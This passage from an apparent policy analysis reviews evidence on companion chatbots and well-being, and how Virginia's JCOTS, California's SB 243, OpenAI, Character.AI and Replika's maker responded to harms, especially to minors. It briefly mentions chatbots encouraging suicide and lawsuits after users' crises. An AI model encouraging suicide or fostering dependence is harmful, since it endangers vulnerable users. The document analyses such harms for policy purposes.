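Surveys and experiments both have results in all three columns of the table, so the disagreement probably comes more from timing, the comparison group and the choice of participants than from the data source. The results are compatible with brief relief for many people, little average change over a few weeks, and lower well-being among the most dependent users, who may have been unhappy already.

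### What lawmakers and companies have acted on

Lawmakers have responded most strongly to cases with a victim and a transcript. JCOTS opens its discussion with headlines about suicides and other crises. It finds little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population, but still recommends that Virginia act on extreme harms. This is reasonable, because a rule against chatbots encouraging suicide would hardly restrict users, even if chatbots rarely do it.

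The attention to children also has a legal cause. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS notes that several states focused on minors for that reason. Ten of the bills that other states passed include provisions specifically for minors. Yet in Morrin and colleagues' reports, half of the people whose age was known were 35 or older.

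Companies have followed a similar pattern. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s that November, after several families had sued. Replika's maker restricted erotic role-play in 2023 after Italy's data protection authority intervened. Users then found their companions cold and dismissive, and some reported heartbreak or depression (Iyer, 2025, *New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'*). The restriction targeted easily quoted messages but upset users whose attachment had been harder to measure.

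California's SB 243 addresses heavy use by requiring companion providers to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. But the annual reports will count crisis referrals, so they won't show whether the reminders changed how long anyone spent chatting. Someone like Gareth, who is 41 and averages 85 minutes a day, wouldn't get the reminders and would appear in the count only if the chatbot referred him to a crisis service.

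UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* urges governments to prevent harm to children instead of reacting to it. To do this for dependence and isolation, regulators would need to know how many users increase their hours month after month, and whether those users see less of other people. Providers could count the users with rising hours from their logs, but they would have to ask those users whether they see less of other people.
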